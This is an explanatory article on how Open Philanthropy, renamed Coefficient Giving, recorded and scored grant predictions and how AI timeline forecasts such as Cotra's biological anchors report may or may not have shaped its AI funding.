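# How Open Philanthropy has used and funded AI forecasting in its decisions

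## The funder, and its predictions about its own grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation that researches causes and recommends where wealthy donors should give. It is one of the largest funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and forecasts appear throughout that work. Staff have made numerical forecasts of when very powerful AI might arrive, and they write predictions about the grants they recommend. The organisation has also paid outside groups to forecast, and from 2024 until March 2026 it did so through a separate forecasting programme. It is easier to establish that this forecasting took place than whether it changed where the money went.

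The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a research group that looks for unusually cost-effective charities. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring staff for their foundation, Good Ventures, as Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy. The joint project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it put its giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors have become more important, but Good Ventures is still the largest. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion given in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

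Most grants start with one member of staff, the grant investigator. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator finds a possible grantee, typically spends one to three months looking into the work, and then sends a write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who decide whether to approve the grant. The organisation generally recommends approved grants to a funding partner such as Good Ventures, which runs its own legal checks and formal approval, instead of paying the grantee itself. Over 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved have been funded, so in practice senior staff make the decision when they read the write-up, and a forecast can change a new grant only up to that point.

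### Where a forecast can enter

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an event that someone can later check. Open Philanthropy described the practice as stating uncertainty in probabilities and keeping score afterward. To predict when an event will happen, forecasters spread their probability over many years and often quote the median, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The main event discussed below is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

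Luke Muehlhauser, who was in charge of improving the organisation's forecasting in its early years, gave two example estimates in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016): a 20% chance that a particular criminal justice campaign would succeed, and a 10% chance that a particular kind of AI technology would arrive within twenty years. The first bears on whether to make one grant, while the second bears on whether to fund AI work at all and, if so, how much and how urgently.

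The most money is at stake when forecasts are used to decide which causes to prioritise and how urgently to fund them. Coefficient Giving compares causes by their importance, how much other funders neglect them and how far philanthropy can help. An early date for transformative AI raises the importance of AI risk and leaves less time to spend money on it. In the letter for 2025, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted the recent past much better than Berger had, and that the leadership was now paying closer attention to that possibility. Evidence that such a forecast had an effect would be a budget, hire or programme that changed after the forecast did, ideally with someone in charge giving the forecast as the reason.

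Showing that forecasts affect decisions on individual grants requires narrower evidence, namely a proposal that senior staff rejected, reduced or enlarged because of a forecast in the write-up.

Open Philanthropy also pays for forecasts mainly for other people to use. When it recommended $2.75 million for Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, it expected better forecasts to help people working on AI and biosecurity make better decisions. Such forecasts can also affect Open Philanthropy's own priorities. Benjamin Tereick, who led the forecasting programme, confirmed in the discussion under *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) that past forecasting grants had been made partly to inform the organisation's own decisions.

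### What staff predict, and who keeps score

The predictions about single grants are the best documented of these, because somebody counted them. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016 and explains it as a way to state the predictions already implicit in a decision, so that staff could review them later. In October 2016, Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation was encouraging predictions "without putting much effort into ensuring their later measurability".

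*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes the routine Open Philanthropy had by 2022 for recording predictions about its grants. The internal write-up for a grant has an optional section with a small table, where the investigator enters a probability, an event and a date, and leaves a column blank for the score. Write-ups contained between three and eight predictions, with little difference between focus areas, and staff averaged about one prediction for every million dollars granted. One investigator gave a 20% chance that researchers would run a human challenge trial (a study that deliberately infects volunteers) of a COVID-19 vaccine candidate by July 2022. Another gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Some predictions concerned the funder's own later opinion, such as an 80% chance that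 it would want to renew the grant, though the forecaster has a good deal of influence over that outcome.

After a grant was approved, its predictions went into a database. If the grant came up for renewal, the investigator usually scored the old predictions while investigating the new grant. Otherwise, the investigator scored them after they fell due. In most cases, the person who wrote a prediction also judged whether it had come true, because the investigator is the one who talks to the grantee and many of the predictions are too detailed for an outsider to judge.

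The database shows each investigator their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an investigator is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely will happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts give no new information. They lack resolution, which means giving high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that won't.

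The Brier score covers both. It takes the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all *n* predictions:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an investigator gives a 70% chance that a grantee will hire a director by June. If the hire happens, the prediction scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. An investigator who predicts 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than always predicting 50%. An investigator whose 70% predictions come true exactly 70% of the time will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on them, which is only slightly better than 0.25.

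### The 2022 review

As of 16 March 2022, Prieto counted 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had fallen due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false. Another 487 were overdue for a score. Staff had set the remaining 115 aside as "not assessed", for instance because the wording was too vague to settle or because checking would have taken too long. Open Philanthropy published the counts behind the calibration curve, from which the last column here follows:

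| Stated probability | Came true | Did not | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 63% |

(A prediction of exactly 30% sits in the 20–30% row, and so on up.)

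The percentages in the last column mostly rise as they should. Prieto called the organisation reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, where staff were overconfident, but that row has only eight predictions, three of which were misses. A reader, Charles Dillon, raised a better objection when Open Philanthropy posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He pointed out that staff seemed overconfident at both ends of the scale, since unlikely things happened more often than they had predicted and likely things less often. Prieto agreed that this was a good point and fitted a line through the ten rows. The 95% interval for its slope ran from 0.772 to 0.996, where 1 would be perfect calibration. Staff were therefore probably somewhat overconfident across the whole scale, though perhaps not by much.

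The mean Brier score was 0.217. In slides for a workshop in June 2022, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, broke the figure into its parts:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty of the events)

About half of the predicted events happened, so a forecaster who knew only that base rate would score 0.25. Miscalibration added almost nothing to the staff's score. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones lowered it by 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, so their predictions gave some information about a grant, but not much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same 0.217 by giving every event either a 68% or a 32% chance.

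Muehlhauser guessed that the forecasts showed so little resolution because investigators made most of them in seconds or minutes. He thought people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, but that resolution takes research on the question at hand. The choice of questions may also matter. Just over half of the scored predictions fall in the three rows from 40% to 70%, and when another reader suggested that investigators may have been picking the questions they were least sure about, Prieto agreed that this was possible. The Metaculus community was averaging 0.150 on yes-or-no questions in May 2022, and untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had scored 0.21. These scores are hard to compare with the investigators' because those forecasters answered different questions and could revise their answers, while a grant investigator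 gets one try.

Self-scoring is the most worrying weakness. An investigator may unintentionally choose easy events or score an ambiguous result in their own favor. If that happened, the staff's true accuracy was somewhat worse than 0.217 suggests. The effect of the overdue predictions is harder to judge. Many belong to active grants that may yet be renewed, and these could be the grants that are going well, but nobody had checked.

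All of these figures are now more than four years old, and the organisation does not appear to have published a second review. Tereick wrote in February 2024 that the forecasting team would occasionally publish insights from its internal work, and gave the 2022 review as the example. The practice has continued, and Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that its grantmakers often make such predictions. Prieto saw no sign of improvement over time in the data up to 2022, and it is unknown whether the grantmakers have got better since. GiveWell started recording grant forecasts in the same period but first reviewed them broadly much later. GiveWell (2024) found that 198 of the 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023 had resolved. It judged its score reasonable but thought its use of forecasting still needed a lot of work.

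### Accuracy and influence

Scores like these are evidence of how well investigators predict what their grantees will do, but they don't show whether anyone acted on the predictions. An investigator could average 0.10 even if no approver read the table of predictions.

Prieto acknowledged in the workshop slides that some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, given "their disconnect from decisions". When Benjamin Stewart asked on the forum how the forecasts affected grant decisions, Prieto answered that they were probably one piece of evidence among others, but that this was a question for the decision-makers. Prieto did not approve grants, so the answer doesn't prove that the predictions went unused, but Prieto had analysed the whole database and could not point to an effect.

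Any effect of the predictions on grant decisions would be hard to find, because staff add them to the database after approval and nearly all of them are therefore about grants that went ahead. Better evidence would be the predictions in write-ups that senior staff turned down, or a grant that was reduced after an investigator gave its main milestone a 30% chance, but no such cases are public. Making predictions could also affect decisions before an approver reads them, if having to put a number on a hoped-for result leads an investigator to reconsider and drop the proposal. Muehlhauser's reasons for the practice also included clearer communication, since "seems likely" can mean 55% to the writer and 90% to the reader. Both benefits are plausible, but a Brier score would not measure either of them.

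Predictions seem most likely to affect funding when a grant comes up for renewal. The investigator scores the old predictions while deciding whether to recommend more funding, and another of Muehlhauser's reasons for the predictions was to compare grantees' progress with what staff had originally expected. A grantee that missed several milestones could well lose its renewal. But Prieto did not compare the scores with the renewal decisions, so this is a guess about how the process ought to work.

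There is also some reason not to make the link too tight. Prieto worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it, because investigators both choose and score their own predictions. Stewart suspected a similar problem with very confident predictions, because an investigator who wants a grant approved has a motive to write 90%. That motive gets stronger as approvers put more weight on the number. The average score is also a poor target because it gives a prediction about a routine hire the same weight as one about the result on which the whole grant depends.

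Prieto wondered whether investigators should spend less time on grant-level predictions and more on broad questions of strategy. In AI, those questions can span decades, but only 13% of the predictions in the 2022 review looked four or more years ahead. A good record on next year's milestones may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead. There is little evidence from elsewhere either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from their track record, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge.

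## The forecasts staff made: biological anchors and the "Most Important Century"

Open Philanthropy made long-range forecasts about AI because its leaders already had a view on AI timelines (when AI will reach a given level) and wanted to know if it was wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, said in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He and some colleagues also suspected that AI might make this the most important century in human history. Karnofsky recalled in *AI Timelines* that they tried the idea on AI researchers and economists but couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote technical reports on the main arguments and sent most of them to outside experts for review. They said the reports were meant to inform grants aimed at the long-term future.

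The best known of these reports is by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy who worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI), Cotra (2020) called it a work in progress that did not represent the institution's view. When she posted it online that September as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Karnofsky nevertheless called the method the biggest input into his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

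### From brains to a date

Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative model, a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. She described the effect as a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The date when a developer could afford the training is only a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, because a developer might have the computing power but lack the right training data, or might find a cheaper method and get there sooner.

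The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest training run of 2019 took about 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology for clues about how much more computation that would take with the algorithms of 2020. She called these clues biological anchors.

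The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. By Cotra's central estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. But AI models learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore raised her median estimate a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have built such a profitable model by then. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

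The evolution anchor is at the other extreme, at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra guessed that the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny worms, together did about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and she multiplied this by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that runs on about ten times the computation of a human brain. For these, Cotra used a formula:

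training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra estimated the number of examples from how much more data existing models needed as they grew. The middle term, which she called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word, or months for learning a difficult new skill. She named it as her biggest source of uncertainty. Raising it from half a minute to nine hours multiplies the median computation by about 3,000.

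The last anchor, the genome anchor, assumes examples several years long but a much smaller model, with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Learning about a thousandth as efficient as a person's | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Examples of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Compact model, examples of several years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
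| Medium-horizon network | Examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement and wrote that other people's intuitions might differ. For the final row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

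The computation needed then falls as researchers find better algorithms. Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years until it reached a limit that depended on the anchor. The amount of computation a developer can afford also rises, under two assumptions described in *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The first is that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. The second is that spending on the largest training run, which Cotra expected to reach $1 billion by 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later compared inputs like these with the estimates of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

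The medium-horizon anchor, for example, starts with a compute requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020. If that requirement halves every two years, it falls to about 3 × 10³¹ by 2040. Cotra estimates that a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and on her price trend it would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in 2040. Her spending trend reaches about $180 billion that year, enough for some 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or about a sixth of the requirement. On these trends, spending would be enough to meet the requirement around 2042.

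This is simpler than the report's calculation. Cotra's trends flatten as they approach their limits, which pushes the crossing later. Each anchor also covers a wide range of possible amounts of computation instead of one. For each year, the full model gives the probability that the amount needed has dropped below the amount a developer can afford.

### The results, and the revision of 2022

The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. It gave an 18% chance by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a 2% chance by 2036 and a median of 2090 for the conservative inputs, and a 45% chance by 2036 and a median of 2040 for the aggressive ones. A funder could reasonably plan very differently at the two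 ends of that range.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because AI progress would then speed up and soon produce models that could automate science too. Such a model could be smaller, and Cotra thought it might learn the work from short examples.

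Another reason was that models had kept improving as developers made them larger, on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. In the other direction, useful commercial products had been slower to appear than she expected, and new research suggested that a brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed.

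She acknowledged that social pressures could push her forecast in either direction. A big revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too little. But most people around her already believed in short timelines, and she rarely heard from anyone who thought hers were too short. It is hard to say which pressure was stronger.

### The "Most Important Century"

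Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive, brought the forecasts to a wider audience in 2021 with his "Most Important Century" essays on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that technology advances as fast as people can have ideas and test them, so AI that could do that work would be like adding a vast number of scientists. Its discoveries would lead to still better AI. Change that might otherwise take many centuries could then fit into years or decades, and what people did beforehand might shape everything after. If such AI is likely this century, he concluded, this century could matter more than any other.

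For the timing, Karnofsky set Cotra's report beside other evidence:

| Evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors, as Karnofsky summarised them | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Years, researchers and computation spent on AI so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about two in three |

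He also drew on two Open Philanthropy reports about economic growth. One extrapolated from the long-run history of growth and projected that growth would explode between 2043 and 2065. The other concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century.

Karnofsky arrived at his own figures by judgement, and the table shows how much he relied on Cotra. Without the biological anchors, little would support an even chance by 2060. The estimate in the third row is far below his, and he took from it mainly that AI is a young field with fast-growing investment, so an early arrival shouldn't be too surprising. The survey results are close to his figures, but he thought AI researchers had not considered the question very hard, and slightly different wording had produced much later dates.

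Karnofsky asked readers to take the hypothesis seriously before experts agreed on it. He argued that no established field was devoted to studying when transformative AI will arrive, and that waiting decades for one could use up the time left to prepare. He compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was already a case for expecting something big, but it didn't fit the patterns institutions usually handle. He also argued that wider attention would bring out any critics who could refute the idea. He accepted that the people discussing it were few and insular and might be deluding themselves, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify that risk.

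### The dispute over method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, criticized the biological anchors in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is very weak evidence of how much the other would need. He also expected researchers to find new ways of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares this to flight, since nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by adding more of what they had. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would not work until the 2050s, someone would probably find better ones first, so AI should come earlier than Cotra's median.

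Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. In his fullest defence of the method, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI through one gigantic run of trial and error, that computation probably wasn't the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could make it arrive much sooner. He concluded from the report that by 2060 developers could probably afford the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had forty years to work on the other obstacles, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects, he would translate "mildly surprised" into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof.

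He then gave the range of probabilities he could sympathise with for each date: 10% to 50% by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, and one-third to 90% by 2100.

The defence supports a latest likely date for AI better than an earliest one. To argue that AI was unlikely to take longer than a certain time, Karnofsky only needed ample computation to be available by then, even if the brain was an imprecise guide to the amount required. The same reasoning can't rule out an early arrival because, as he had admitted, a better algorithm could make the huge training runs unnecessary. His ceiling of 50% by 2036 therefore rested more on his sense that too many uncertain things would have to go right within fifteen years. The ranges are also very wide. They give a funder good reason to take AI risk seriously, but little help in deciding whether to spend the money over ten years or forty.

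### How the forecasts have aged

Cotra had extended the trends in algorithms, prices and spending as if AI would have no effect on them, a gap she acknowledged in 2022. AI that is useful before it is transformative should attract more investment and do some of the research, and faster research should bring better AI sooner. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built this feedback into a model in 2023, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

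Cotra made a larger error in forecasting algorithmic progress, which she had spent little time on. In 2025, John Crox compared her inputs and Davidson's with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters came close on the growth of spending and the fall in prices. That was a considerable success, since AlphaStar had cost only around $1 million to train and Cotra was predicting runs a thousand times as expensive by 2025. But they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, they expected the effective computation behind the largest models to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years.

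Cotra had based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because she thought researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later research found faster progress at the frontier, where there was still a lot to gain, than on the old image task, which had become easy and left little room for improvement. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that admission at the time, though mainly to support a different criticism, about the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

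Most of the argument was about the anchors themselves, but they turned out to matter much less. Astral Codex Ten points out that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the date, but the new paradigm he expected has not arrived. Developers have mostly got their gains from more computation and better use of it, as Cotra's approach assumed.

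The model's forecast was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, noted that Cotra had entered single values for key rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have made early dates more likely. The model put only about 8% probability on dates before 2030.

The headline date of 2050 is harder to assess, because it is still a long way off and Cotra defined the event by its effect on the economy. World growth in late 2026 is far below 30%, so transformative AI in her sense has not arrived, even though models have become more capable. People often conflate AI's capabilities with its economic effects. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a panel on which seven or eight of the ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the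 ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade.

Her latest view, from the same interview, is that by the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. She did not give a new median for the economic event, but she said such AI might need only another year or two to start running the factories and machines that make more of it. If so, growth on the scale she described in 2020 could begin in the 2030s, well before the median she published.

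## Whether the timeline forecasts changed what was funded

The clearest statement that a forecast affected Open Philanthropy's AI funding came four years before Cotra's report. In May 2016, when the organisation was about to make AI risk a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would probably have been a focus area even without his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. But he said that holding this view was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to".

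This is better evidence than most, because Karnofsky set the priority and gave the forecast as a reason at the time. But he didn't say how much less he would have spent if he had put the chance at 3%, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Little formal analysis supported the number. The survey Karnofsky found most useful had asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that people answered such surveys without much thought, and he relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were his friends and, as he acknowledged, not a representative sample of researchers. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10%, but highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

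Arguments other than the timeline forecast first persuaded Karnofsky to take AI risk seriously. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he said he had once assumed that experts had good reasons for not worrying about it. He later concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, had noticed an important problem early. He called such changes of mind a major factor in the organisation's decision to work on AI. The forecast seems to have affected how highly AI ranked once other arguments had brought it under consideration. Even then, he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he saw "much room for debate" about ranking it so highly.

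Cotra's report could still have overturned that ranking. Her best guess for 2036 was above Karnofsky's 10%, but her conservative inputs gave a much lower probability, and a funder who believed it would have had reason to reconsider the ranking. Karnofsky kept his claim of at least 10%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander wrote that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. If it did, it probably did so by confirming a priority that Open Philanthropy had already set.

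### The dispute of December 2025

Yudkowsky thinks the forecasts did affect funding, and for the worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he charged that the organisation had let badly mistaken views control its funding. His examples were Cotra's median of about thirty years and a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, that put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the funder's view, and that his own group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should address those premises when making its case for funding.

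He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong with evidence that those who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had directed substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Evidence that colleagues had been free to disagree would not be enough.

Some replies dealt only with what people had believed. The philosopher Toby Ord reported a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave median dates for human-level AI. The median of those dates was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Neither reply settles much by Yudkowsky's standard, because neither man was describing the people who controlled the grants.

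Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, answered the charge about funding in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He said he had spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and checking that it was taking the best opportunities in each case. He has since raised his estimate to above 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier view might count as a bad forecast, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

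But Karnofsky denied that a bad forecast means bad decisions. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the risk, but doesn't need a full probability distribution over its future price. He also argued that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them had wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and less for policy. Some had wanted the organisation to maximise the amount it gave away. He said he wouldn't want more of that attitude even if powerful AI were a year away.

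The most direct answer to Yudkowsky came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded. He wrote in the same thread that many staff gave extra attention to scenarios where AI came soon and was dangerous, because they thought they could do more good there. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He also thought the programme would have looked completely different if staff had simply done what was best for AI more than thirty years away with a risk below 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as evidence.

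A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another grantee, partly agreed with both sides. The researcher wrote that if one had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy in about 2020, a median timeline of thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin would be fair. But the researcher thought those beliefs made little difference to technical grants, because nearly everyone prefers to act on the cases they can influence. The researcher also remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to give an opinion because grantees might shape their views to suit the funder.

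Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He expected that if a funder thinks disaster is distant and unlikely but pays for some papers just in case, those papers will do more harm than good. He blamed both the selection of grantees and researchers' awareness of who paid them. One refusal to share an opinion is weak evidence against that, since a grantee could guess the opinion from Cotra's report.

The replies mostly leave Yudkowsky's account of the organisation's beliefs unchallenged, but they undermine his claim that those beliefs shaped its funding. But the replies are all recollections, and nearly everyone involved had a stake. Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, Shlegeris and the other researcher had worked for groups that received grants, and Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money than it got. The one MIRI grant that came up in the discussion suggests a different motive. According to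 a commenter, Open Philanthropy's write-up said it could have chosen any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and picked the lowest because of the signal it would send.

Published forecasts may also be a poor guide to what the funder believed. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept confidential because they feared it would draw more people into building AI. An engineer who worked on Davidson's 2023 model, which had an earlier median, said a basic version existed by December 2021.

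### Thresholds and medians

Much of this disagreement comes from treating a median as if it were the number that decides a grant. Whether to have an AI programme at all depends on a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period a funder cares about, *B* the good the programme would do if it does, and *C* the good the same money would do elsewhere. If the programme is useful only in that case, it is worth funding when

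p × B > C, or p > C/B

If the programme would do ten times as much good as the alternative, the threshold is 10%. Karnofsky never presented his 10% as the result of such a sum, but treating it as a threshold shows how little the later forecasts could change:

| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median | At least 10% by 2036? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020, conservative inputs | 2% | 2090 | No |
| Cotra 2020, best guess | 18% | 2050 | Yes |
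| Cotra 2022, personal view | 35% | about 2040 | Yes |
| Cotra 2020, aggressive inputs | 45% | 2040 | Yes |
| Karnofsky 2025 | over 50% | about 2031 | Yes |

The median moves by almost twenty years between the second row and the last, but the answer in the final column stays the same. A higher *p* makes the programme more valuable, which is a reason to give it more money. However, the funder would have started the programme under any of those four forecasts.

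Shlegeris's argument also makes the choice of grants less sensitive to the median. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives by 2036. A grant designed for an early arrival would do six units of good if AI came early and none otherwise, while a grant designed for a late arrival would do one unit if AI came late and none otherwise. The early-arrival grant then does an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units of good, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late-arrival grant. The early-arrival grant is the better choice even though a late arrival is four times as likely, and it remains better unless the chance of an early arrival falls below about 14%. A funder with a median of 2050 could therefore reasonably choose a portfolio built for the 2030s. The six units are an invented figure, however, and early-arrival grants may not have that advantage in practice.

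The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a similar doubt with Cotra in 2021. He suggested that persuading everyone to move their median forecast from 2050 to 2032 might not matter much, because people choose their work mainly by how tractable and neglected it is and how well it suits them. Cotra (2021) disagreed in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum. She said the shift "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization", and that the organisation was running internal projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines. She didn't say which grants or budgets would change.

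If the timeline forecasts changed what was funded, they most likely did so by changing the pace of spending. A foundation that wants to spend $10 billion evenly before transformative AI arrives would spend about $333 million a year if it expected that to take thirty years, and about $667 million a year if it expected fifteen. To spend at the faster rate, it would probably have to accept grants it would otherwise have turned down.

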